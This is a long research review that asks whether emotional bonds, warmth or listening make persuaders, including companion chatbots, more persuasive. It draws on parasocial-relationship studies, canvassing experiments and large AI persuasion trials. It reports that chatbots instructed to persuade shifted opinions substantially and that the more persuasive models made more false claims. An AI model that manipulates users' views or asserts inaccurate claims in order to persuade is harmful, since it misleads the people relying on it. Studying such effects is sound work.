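All of these theories are about people or characters played by people. The case for applying them to chatbots comes largely from Clifford Nass and his colleagues, who argued in *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994) that people automatically follow social rules with computers even though they know computers don't warrant it. They took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the findings still held.

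In one of these experiments, which tested influence, Nass, Fogg and Moon told some participants that they and a computer were a team whose results depended on each other (*Can Computers Be Teammates?*, 1996). These participants rated the computer's information more highly and moved further towards its suggestions than participants who worked with the computer but were not on its team. This is close to amplification, although a team that a researcher has just announced is a very weak bond.

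The idea that computers are social actors implies that a bond with a chatbot should have the same effects as a bond with a person, even among users who say that the chatbot is only a program. Attachment should therefore make a chatbot's arguments more persuasive only if bonds between people make their arguments more persuasive.

The original findings may also be out of date. Heyselaar's *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) repeated an early experiment on politeness towards computers and did not find it. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to new technology and stop once they are used to it. That could happen with companion chatbots, but they ask about users' personal lives, which desktop computers did not, and this might keep people responding socially.

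### The history of the parasocial concept

In September 1943 the American singer Kate Smith spent 18 hours on the radio asking listeners to buy war bonds, and they pledged about $39 million. The sociologist Robert Merton studied the broadcast in *Mass Persuasion* (1946) and found that many listeners thought Smith was sincere and felt almost as if they knew her. That bond seems to have helped persuade them, but Smith also made dozens of appeals in one day, for a cause most Americans supported, to people who had chosen to listen. No stranger read the same script for comparison, so we don't know how much the bond added to the pledges.

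Donald Horton and Richard Wohl named this kind of bond in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956). They wrote about the quiz hosts, announcers and interviewers of early television, who looked into the camera and chatted as if to a single viewer. They called such a performer a "persona" and emphasised that the persona was dependable. It appeared at the same hour every week with the same character, so fans could fit it into their routines and feel they knew it better each time. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme in which an unnamed woman spoke tenderly to a listener she addressed as her lover.

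Horton and Wohl describe the relationship as one-sided. The performer controls it, the viewer can't change it except by leaving, and it doesn't develop through mutual effort. A companion chatbot has the same constant character and regular availability, but it can also ask a user about something they mentioned days earlier, such as a job interview, which a broadcast performer couldn't do for each listener.

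Researchers were slow to take up the concept, but many later did. *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences* (2023) has separate chapters on health, politics and consumer behaviour, the areas where people have most wanted to know whether a bond with a media figure changes minds.

### What the parasocial meta-analysis found

The broadest summary of this research is *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 120 studies from four decades. Tukachinsky and colleagues found that parasocial relationships are strongly correlated with persuasive outcomes. People with a stronger bond to a media figure tend to be closer to the figure's position, or to do more of what the figure recommends.

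A correlation of this kind does not measure amplification, because devoted fans of a podcast host may have shared the host's opinions before they first heard the podcast. In the meta-analysis, parasocial relationships were also strongly correlated with homophily, meaning similarity between the person and the media figure. People grow fond of figures who resemble them, and people who resemble each other often share opinions. Some of the link between bonds and persuasion could therefore be agreement that existed before the bond formed.

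Loneliness looks like a weaker explanation. Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant relationship between social deficiencies and parasocial relationships, so these bonds don't seem to be mainly a substitute for friends. The finding may not apply to chatbots, since in the Gallup survey described earlier, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others.

Tukachinsky and colleagues also compared parasocial relationships with parasocial interaction, the momentary sense of being in contact with someone. The two were only moderately correlated, but their associations with persuasive outcomes did not differ. If these associations are causal, an hour with a friendly persona might persuade as much as a year with one, and short experiments would be more informative than they seem. But the same result would be expected if both kinds of questionnaire mainly measured whether people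 liked the figure.

Another limitation is that studies of influencers often don't measure whether people changed their minds. *Social media influencers talk about politics* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined how parasocial relationships affect young followers' perception of the information, their receptivity to it and their intention to share it. Someone can share a favourite creator's video without being persuaded by it, because they like the creator or already agreed.

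### A field experiment with social media creators

The strongest evidence on parasocial relationships comes from an experiment that randomly assigned people creators to follow. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 presidential campaign and encouraged most of them to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December.

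There were three kinds of creator. Some were progressive but mostly apolitical, making videos about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrity news and occasionally about political issues such as health care costs. Others were progressive and mostly political, and a placebo set made non-political videos. Another group of participants followed no new creators but received short summaries of similar progressive messages by text and email every two weeks. A control group received nothing.

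Recommending a creator is not enough to make people watch, so Chmel and colleagues offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. The questions covered only non-political details. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator, or roughly 60 in all. The researchers later asked all participants to divide $100 between charities with different political leanings, and carried out 50 randomly chosen decisions.

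The table compares the quiz groups and the text-and-email group with the control group. Policy views and donations are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more liberal results.

| | Political share of the creators' videos | Policy views just before the election | Donations in January | Share giving to any liberal cause (control group: 61%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly apolitical creators | 20% | +0.04 | +0.21 | +12 points |
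| Mostly political creators | 77% | +0.02 | +0.16 | +9 points |
| Non-political creators | 10% | −0.07 | +0.05 | +6 points |
| Texts and emails | not applicable | +0.02 | +0.09 | +5 points |

The effects on policy views are small and uncertain. Neither progressive group differed clearly from the control group. Chmel and colleagues report a liberal shift of about 0.1 standard deviations or slightly more, but this is relative to people who followed non-political creators, who had moved to the right. The researchers suspect that this group moved because it spent more time on social media, where the content was more conservative than its members were.

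The donation results are firmer evidence, and they remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 94 comparisons. But participants who followed non-political creators were also 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to support a liberal cause. Videos of animals and cover songs probably did not persuade them to do that, so part of the increase in the other groups may not be due to persuasion either.

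The texts and emails provide the most useful comparison for amplification because they were meant to keep the issues and perspectives the same while changing the messenger. Followers of mostly apolitical creators scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on liberal donations than people who got the messages, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.23. On policy views before the election, the gap was 0.02, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12. A familiar messenger may have increased donations, but the difference could also reflect attention, since five bullet points every two weeks are much easier to ignore than dozens of videos, especially when a quiz on the videos pays $20.

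### Whether the creators' influence came from a bond

Participants said they felt "very" or "extremely" connected to about a quarter of their creators. Chmel and colleagues argue that parasocial bonds and trust made the mostly apolitical creators more persuasive per political video. Followers of these creators would have seen about 12 political videos among their 60, compared with about 46 for followers of political creators, yet the effects were similar in size.

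I would expect the same pattern if most of the persuasion came from the first dozen videos and later ones repeated them. The two groups of creators also made different kinds of videos. The apolitical creators made their policy videos with the Better Internet Initiative, a programme that supplied topics and checked facts, while the political creators mostly made ordinary partisan commentary.

The participants' ratings fit an explanation based on trust better than one based on closeness. At the end of the study, they rated the mostly apolitical creators 0.29 points more trustworthy than the political ones on a five-point scale. Their ratings of how connected they felt to the creators differed by only 0.06 points, well within the margin of error. A creator who rarely takes sides may seem more honest when they do, even to viewers who don't feel close to them.

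Within the groups, Chmel and colleagues also found larger effects among people who felt more connected to their creators and trusted them more. These people had not watched noticeably more videos. But they gave the ratings after months of watching, by which time a persuasive video could have raised their opinion of the creator. The researchers therefore predicted each person's ratings from characteristics measured beforehand, and found a similar but less precise pattern. This addresses the order of events, but the study did not randomly assign closeness, so the pattern could still arise because people who bond easily are also easier to persuade.

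Two of the co-authors came from the Better Internet Initiative's side of the collaboration, although only the academics collected and analysed the data.

Five months is also a short time to follow someone, and Chmel and colleagues think they probably underestimated the influence of creators whom people chose for themselves. But they also cite two studies that give reasons for doubt. In a month-long experiment by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025), following political influencers on TikTok did not change college students' attitudes. Kim and York (2025) studied people who had long commented on Instagram lifestyle influencers' posts, and found that these loyal followers disengaged when the influencers suddenly became political after the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas conflict. A strong bond with an influencer evidently did not keep followers engaged once the posts turned political, and users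 of a companion chatbot might also disengage if it started campaigning.

### Deep canvassing

Research on political canvassing provides evidence from two-way conversations. In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks a voter about their views, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) tested the method in three field experiments with 6,869 voters in seven US locations. The conversations were about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people.

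In the first experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. Otherwise identical conversations that added a non-judgemental exchange of stories reduced hostility to unauthorised immigrants by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. This effect is small, but few attempts to change such attitudes have lasting effects.

Many people thought, with good reason, that listening was essential to the method. In *Listening and attitude change*, DeMarree, Chang and colleagues reviewed research suggesting that good listening makes people feel psychologically safe and reflect with a more open mind, so that they consider perspectives they would otherwise avoid. Kalla and Broockman's experiment could not isolate the effect of listening, because the canvassers added listening and stories together.

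### The experiment that separated listening from the story

Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. In the study, 1,485 US participants each had a video conversation of about ten minutes with a trained professional canvasser working for the researchers. The subject was again unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgemental listening while the participant gave their opinions. Participants answered questions immediately afterwards and again five weeks later.

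This gives the four groups needed to calculate amplification, with good listening in place of a strong bond.

The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the changes lasted. When the canvasser listened especially well, participants thought better of the canvasser and processed the conversation more, as the researchers intended. But the story was just as persuasive when the canvasser had not listened especially well.

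This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of liking, because participants had a better opinion of the person talking to them, but this made no detectable difference to whether that person changed their minds. It also fits poorly with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, under which extra thought should make a well-argued message more persuasive. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, concludes in Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that listening has clear value between people but may have a more limited role in changing minds than previously thought.

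A story about one immigrant's life may not make people feel lectured, which would leave little resistance for a good listener to remove. Listening might have helped more with a blunt argument. Or listening may have had two effects that cancelled out. A participant who explains their objections to immigration to a sympathetic listener may like that listener more but also become surer of the objections. A companion chatbot could easily have a similar effect, hearing a user out so kindly that they leave more convinced of what they already thought.

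Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, likewise found that high-quality listening consistently made speakers more open to political opponents but did not change their political attitudes. So a survey that asked chatbot users how open-minded they felt after a conversation could show a substantial benefit from warmth even if nobody had changed their position.

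The listening experiment is large, but it could still miss an amplification that matters. If the 1,485 participants were divided equally, each group had about 371 people. The standard error of the amplification would be 2/√371, or about 0.10 standard deviations, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.20. Adjusting for an earlier measure of the same attitudes with a correlation of 0.8 would shrink that margin to about 0.12. The experiment could then detect a doubling of a large effect, but it could easily miss an extra 0.05 standard deviations, which would be more than half of the entire effect in Kalla and Broockman's first experiment.

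### Why ten minutes of listening may not stand in for a bond

The experiment did not try to produce attachment, which involves wanting to come back. A canvasser who listens well for ten minutes on a video call makes a good impression on a stranger, but the stranger is not distressed when the call ends and has no reason to expect another.

Trust in someone's goodwill also usually depends on past experience with them. A user who told a persona about an eating disorder and found it kind and discreet over the next six months has evidence of how it treats them, or at least feels that they do. Ten minutes of attention from a stranger who wants to discuss immigration provides very little such evidence, and a suspicious participant might see the attention as a persuasion technique.

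The contrast between the groups was probably also modest. Participants in the ordinary conversations still talked to a trained professional over video, and many may have liked that person. The difference between a good listener and an average one is probably much smaller than the difference between a companion chatbot someone has used for two years and a chatbot they first opened this morning.

Most Americans have also had years to form an opinion on immigration, and a friendly canvasser has no special knowledge of the participant. People ask companions about decisions on which their opinions are less settled, such as whether to forgive a sister or accept a job in another city, and the companion has more information about the person asking. A bond could make a companion more persuasive about these decisions even if it has no effect on political arguments.

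A long relationship might also make the chatbot less persuasive. Over two years, a user has plenty of time to notice that their companion forgets things, makes mistakes and agrees with nearly everything they say.

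## Persuasion experiments that vary a chatbot's arguments or its label

Chatbots are convenient for studying persuasion because a researcher can have thousands of people talk to the same model and change only its instructions, or only what people hear about it beforehand. In the experiments below, most participants had met the chatbot minutes earlier and had no reason to feel attached to it. Their opinions still moved, often by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, so a chatbot doesn't need a bond to persuade people. It's harder to tell whether a bond would make it more persuasive, because these researchers mostly didn't try to create one.

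### Facts, listening and personal details

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and several universities published in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

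The model received a randomly chosen prompt on how to persuade. The simplest prompt, an instruction to be as persuasive as it could, moved people by 8.3 points. A prompt to provide plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. The next-best strategy beat the simple prompt by only 1.4 points. Two strategies did worse than the simple prompt: moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the model listened before it argued.

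Deep canvassing is the strategy closest to what a good companion does, so its poor result is evidence against the idea that listening makes people easier to persuade. The test doesn't isolate the effect of listening, though, because conversations could last at most ten turns, and a model that spends the first few listening has fewer left for arguments.

Personalisation made the chatbot only slightly more persuasive. The simplest method gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it. Other methods also used details such as age, education and political party to train the model or select its replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

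This makes tailoring seem a weaker explanation for any persuasive advantage companion chatbots have. But people disclose much less in a survey form than in a year of confiding in a companion, and those disclosures may also be more useful for arguing about a personal decision than about rail nationalisation.

How developers trained a model mattered more. For example, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training shifted people's views by 11.8 and 8.6 points.

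Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues argue that information explains much of this pattern. They counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and found that strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variability in effects across all conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves.

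These percentages describe differences between the conditions' average effects. They don't mean that facts produced 44% of the persuasion, or that the other 56% came from a bond, which no condition varied. The researchers also randomised prompts rather than claims, and prompting a model for evidence may make it sound more confident as well as better informed.

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims under the information prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive. The institute's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable ones.

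According to the summary, people also might not sit through long, information-dense conversations outside a survey. Companion users already choose to spend a lot of time talking to a chatbot, so this limit may matter less for them.

### Debate champions and canvassers

If human connection gives a persuader an important advantage, skilled humans should do well against an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Most of the conversations were about ten UK policy positions.

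The 56 debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second round after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitudes relative to control | AI's lead over them |
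|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its persuasive effect also fell by 4.2 points, which eliminated its lead over the coached debaters.

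Participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, even though it was less persuasive. They rated it about 12 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much it taught them. They also felt 6.8 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue, slowing the AI mainly weakened the information it gave, but the experiment doesn't rule out that reduced rapport also made it less persuasive.

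The conversations with human persuaders gave similar evidence. In 71% of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on information.

The pattern is less clear for behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Relative to the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which may explain most of its advantage. But participants also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so warmth may have contributed too.

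Other evidence suggests that attitudes and actions respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested eight strategies on both attitudes and behaviour. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, this earlier work found that AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. A bond might matter more for getting a user to do something than for changing what they think.

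Most of the attitude change also faded. Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A companion chatbot could repeat its arguments before their effect faded, although *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that repetition doesn't always have a large effect.

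All these persuaders were strangers to their audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A companion chatbot could have both the AI's supply of claims and a friend's familiarity, and this experiment didn't test how persuasive that combination would be.

### Removing rapport and removing facts

The studies of conspiracy beliefs come closer to separating the two. In the first, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by about 20%. The chatbot was well informed, but it was also patient and polite, so it wasn't clear what had changed people's minds.

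In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then removed possible causes one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A model summarized each belief in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then had three rounds of chat with GPT-4 and rated the statement again.

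| Condition | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: the AI argued with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| Just the facts | They told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | They told the AI to be as brief as possible, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
| Open about its aim | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
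| Debate | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Shorter statement | They left participants' own evidence out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
| Earlier rating | They asked for the first rating before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The just-the-facts and concise prompts made the AI nearly cold, though no prompt told it to be. GPT-4o rated the first message of each conversation for features such as building rapport and finding common ground. Rapport was 1.42 standard deviations lower in the just-the-facts condition than in the standard one, and 1.12 lower in the concise condition. The amount of factual rebuttal barely changed. Belief fell at least as far in both conditions as in the standard one.

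The interval for the just-the-facts condition runs from 3.7 points less persuasion than the standard conversation to 4.9 points more. Losing most of the rapport could therefore have reduced the effect by up to a third without the experiment detecting it. The interval for the concise condition allows for a loss of only about 1.5 points, but brevity may have made the chatbot more persuasive in other ways, hiding a larger loss from reduced rapport.

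In the no-facts condition, the AI still had to say that the theory was false, but it could not use counterevidence, alternative explanations or critical thinking. Instead it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Its rapport score was almost identical to the standard AI's, but its persuasive effect was about two thirds smaller.

Some of the remaining 3.8 points may not have been persuasion. In the second experiment, people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, still lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. The abstract of an earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, described the result without counterevidence as a null effect, but the newer analysis finds a small effect.

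Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the no-facts prompt is crude. It removed specific facts, citations and precision together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. A model is also unlikely to perform at its best when instructed to change someone's mind without giving a reason.

Costello and colleagues also compared individual conversations. Messages with more factual rebuttal were associated with larger falls in belief, of about 4.9 points per standard deviation, whereas rapport had no detectable association (−0.1 points, interval −2.2 to 1.9). This evidence is weaker than the comparison of conditions because the AI might have done more to build rapport with people who sounded stubborn, which would make rapport look less useful than it was.

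The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was needed. A full dialogue reduced belief by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the person's stated reasons reduced it by 11.8. Relative to the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. A single message leaves almost no opportunity for a relationship to form, so most of the effect can't have depended on one.

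One result does suggest that feelings about the source matter. Before describing their belief, participants in this and two earlier experiments rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". The effect of the conversation, relative to a control group, was 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust on the seven-point scale. This is the same difference-of-differences calculation that defines amplification, except that it uses trust in AI instead of a bond.

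That is a sizeable difference, though people with low trust still moved by 10.7 points. The question doesn't separate relational trust from trust in competence, since someone could agree with it because they think ChatGPT is usually right. The researchers also could not randomise trust, so trusting people may just be easier to persuade in general.

### The same argument in a different style

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tried to keep the argument constant while changing how the chatbot delivered it. Their two experiments covered immigration (1,862 participants) and what schools should teach (1,819 participants). GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position in one of four ways. It wrote a single generic message, wrote a single message tailored to the person's background, argued over six turns of conversation, or conducted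 a six-turn "motivational interview". Motivational interviewing is a therapy technique in which the interviewer asks reflective questions and lets people find their own reasons to change.

To check that they had changed the style without changing the content, the researchers used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They first embedded everything the AI had written to each participant and plotted the results in two dimensions. Texts from the same condition clustered together, which showed that the four styles were different. The researchers then had GPT-4o summarise the AI's main argument to each participant in one sentence, and embedded only the summaries. The conditions now overlapped heavily, and the main remaining division was between liberal and conservative arguments.

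This check shows that the conditions shared a main point, but not that their arguments were of equal quality. "Immigration strengthens the economy" could summarise a message with one vague assertion or one with eight statistics, and the studies above suggest that this difference matters a lot.

Argyle and colleagues say that the AI offered no new information or arguments in the motivational interviewing condition and worked with whatever participants brought up. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that the facts and claims were identical across all the groups, which can't be right for the interviews.

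On average, the AI moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than one generic message, though the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more. Motivational interviewing, in which the AI listened attentively but offered no arguments, was often the least effective approach. I think the lack of arguments explains this better than the gentle manner does.

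The result for conversation conflicts with the *Science* study, in which talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. One possible reason is that the later models put more information into each turn. Counting the claims in each of Argyle and colleagues' conditions would help test this explanation.

Petrova also notes that an argument from a close friend might trigger different psychological responses than the same argument in an anonymous survey. The styles in this experiment differed in tailoring and interaction, but nobody had time to become fond of the AI. Experiments that directly vary warmth or small talk come closer to testing whether attachment affects persuasion.

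### Changing only the label

Another way to study the source's effect is to have an AI write every message but tell some participants that they are talking to a person. If who people think is speaking affects how persuaded they are, the label should change how much their opinions shift.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. Each had two rounds of chat with GPT-4o. The researchers introduced it to some as an AI and to others as an "expert", and separately gave it either a neutral or a human-like tone. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points and the other beliefs by about 5, and these drops did not differ significantly by label or tone.

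Among participants whose partner was labelled an "expert", 45% later wrote about it in terms that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who had suspected an AI. They also report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 to 1 in favour of no effect of label or tone. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data. This one is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model that included these effects had six extra terms and Bayes factors penalise unnecessary complexity.

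*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that did find a difference. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

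The reason seems to be that people don't think they can change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having a fixed, built-in one. If people can't win the AI over, they have less reason to raise objections, and raising fewer may make them more receptive to the opposing view.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite effect of the label. An AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, but more so when people thought it was human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, gives that study's sample as 554. It also describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

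Of three experiments with similar designs, one found that an AI label had no effect, one found a positive effect and one found a negative effect. The topics may explain some of the difference. People have little at stake in when to exercise and may argue mainly for the sake of the conversation, whereas someone who distrusts official accounts of COVID-19 has reasons to distrust a technology company's chatbot too. In older research, the positive and negative effects roughly cancel out. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their effects on attitudes or actual behaviour.

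These experiments also share a weakness. The same AI writes to both groups, but its messages can differ because it replies live. A participant who argues back gets rebuttals that a quieter participant never sees. To isolate the effect of the label completely, researchers would need to write one message in advance and show it unchanged to both groups.

Other beliefs about the source can affect persuasion even when everyone knows it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. A user who thinks a companion is on their side might trust it more, but affection may not increase persuasion by the same amount that suspicion reduces it.

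### What this implies for a persona that feels half human

A companion that texts like a friend may be at a disadvantage because its messages are short. The slowed-down AI lost 4.2 points of persuasion when it wrote similarly short messages of about 50 words. If a companion makes a dozen claims where an ordinary assistant would make three dozen, the bond would have to add several points to make up the difference. However, the companion has many more conversations in which to persuade the user.

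The labels are harder to apply to a persona such as a Replika partner, because its users know it is a program but may react to it as they would to a person. Tomaino's explanation suggests that persuasion depends on whether users think the persona can change its mind. A persona that says "you've convinced me" would seem persuadable, so its user might argue back and be less persuaded. A user who is attached to a persona but thinks its opinions come from its programming would have little reason to argue.

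Ballot and colleagues' results point in the other direction. If thinking of a chatbot as an AI makes it less persuasive, a familiar persona with a human manner might partly offset that. The two effects could cancel out. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, a human-like tone made no difference.

Researchers also have no reason to expect a half-human persona's effect to fall halfway between a human's and a machine's. One user might see no point in arguing with a machine but still believe that it cares about them, and both beliefs would lower their resistance. Another might feel the need to defend their opinions, as they would with a friend, while remembering that a company wrote the persona's instructions. Before any persuasive message, researchers could distinguish these users by asking whether they think the persona has opinions of its own and whether they could change those opinions. They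 could then count the objections each user raises.

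## Single-session experiments on chatbot warmth and rapport

A researcher can test whether a bond makes a chatbot more persuasive by trying to create a small bond in the laboratory. Some participants get a chatbot that makes small talk, confides in them or praises them, others get one that doesn't, and both groups then hear the same argument. A few experiments come close to this design, all of them limited to a single session. The friendlier chatbots were generally no more persuasive, and sometimes less so, but it is doubtful that most of these experiments created a bond.

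### Early experiments with computers that confide and chat

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, studied how computers could get consumers to reveal intimate information. People revealed more when the computer also disclosed something about itself and when the exchange became gradually more personal. Such exchanges also made people more likely to buy a product afterwards.

Companion chatbots often confide in their users, so this finding is an early reason for concern. But a purchase doesn't show that the buyer's opinion of the product changed, and it may not have come from fondness for the computer. After answering a series of increasingly personal questions, people may have got used to going along with the computer.

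Schulman and Bickmore (2009), in *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, measured attitudes directly. They expected rapport to aid persuasion because earlier experiments had found that people agree to a stranger's request more readily after a little contact, in one case after just sitting quietly in the same room.

The 47 participants talked with a software agent called Elizabeth. Some read its words as text on a screen, while others saw an animated character that gestured and spoke in a synthetic voice. In both versions, the agent either introduced itself and left after four turns or made small talk for about 20 turns, asking how participants were, responding sympathetically, and mentioning that it was "only a couple of years old".

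Participants then ranked ten statements about exercise by importance and answered the bond questions from the Working Alliance Inventory. Next, the agent spent about 30 turns arguing for exercise, using a nearly identical script in every condition, and participants ranked the statements again. The table shows how far the rankings moved towards the agent's position, where 1 means an average move of one place.

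| Agent | Small talk | Attitude gain | Bond score | Rating of the argument (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 0.41 | 4.56 | 6.44 |
| Text | Yes | 0.20 | 4.40 | 5.99 |
| Animated character | No | 0.83 | 4.56 | 5.87 |
| Animated character | Yes | −0.03 | 5.08 | 6.56 |

Averaged over both versions of the agent, the gain was about 0.6 places without small talk and 0.1 with it. This difference was statistically significant, but each group had only 9 to 13 people, so the true difference could be much smaller. There was no sign that small talk helped.

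Small talk also did not significantly raise the measured bond. Schulman and Bickmore suggest that their particular dialogue may have been ineffective, or that one short conversation is too little, since a stable alliance in counselling may take several sessions. The format probably also limited any effect, because participants had to choose each reply from a list of two to six. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), where people could ask a robot their own questions as they worked with it, small talk did raise their ratings of rapport. Novelty may explain some of that increase, as one participant kept talking because they "wanted to see the robot's response to questions".

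Schulman and Bickmore's participants who felt a stronger bond with Elizabeth tended to rate its argument more highly (a correlation of 0.45), but the correlation between bond and attitude change was −0.14. With 47 people, the 95% interval around the correlation with attitude change runs from about −0.41 to 0.15, which is compatible with at most a weak positive relationship. Participants answered the bond questions before they heard the argument, so being persuaded can't have raised their bond scores.

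The group that met the animated character and had small talk rated the argument highest, at 6.56 out of 7, but its views didn't change. A company using these ratings to choose among the four versions would have picked the version that didn't persuade users.

Schulman and Bickmore use the Elaboration Likelihood Model to explain the result. Exercise matters personally to most people, so participants would have given less weight to the source. In interviews afterwards, many said they had relied on what was relevant to them or on their own experience. This could explain why small talk didn't help, but it is less clear why it would do harm. Perhaps 20 turns of small talk made people impatient, or made the later argument look like the real purpose of the chat.

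### The same arguments in a warm or neutral tone

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, ran a much larger test with a recent language model, GPT-5.4. Their 407 UK participants read about Harborview, an invented city considering a flood-barrier system. Experts had recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant running on the model then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered both questions again.

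The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and gave the assistant the same ones for every participant, along with a reply template of a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing sentence. The assistant still worded its replies live, so the messages weren't quite yoked, but the arguments varied less than in most chatbot studies.

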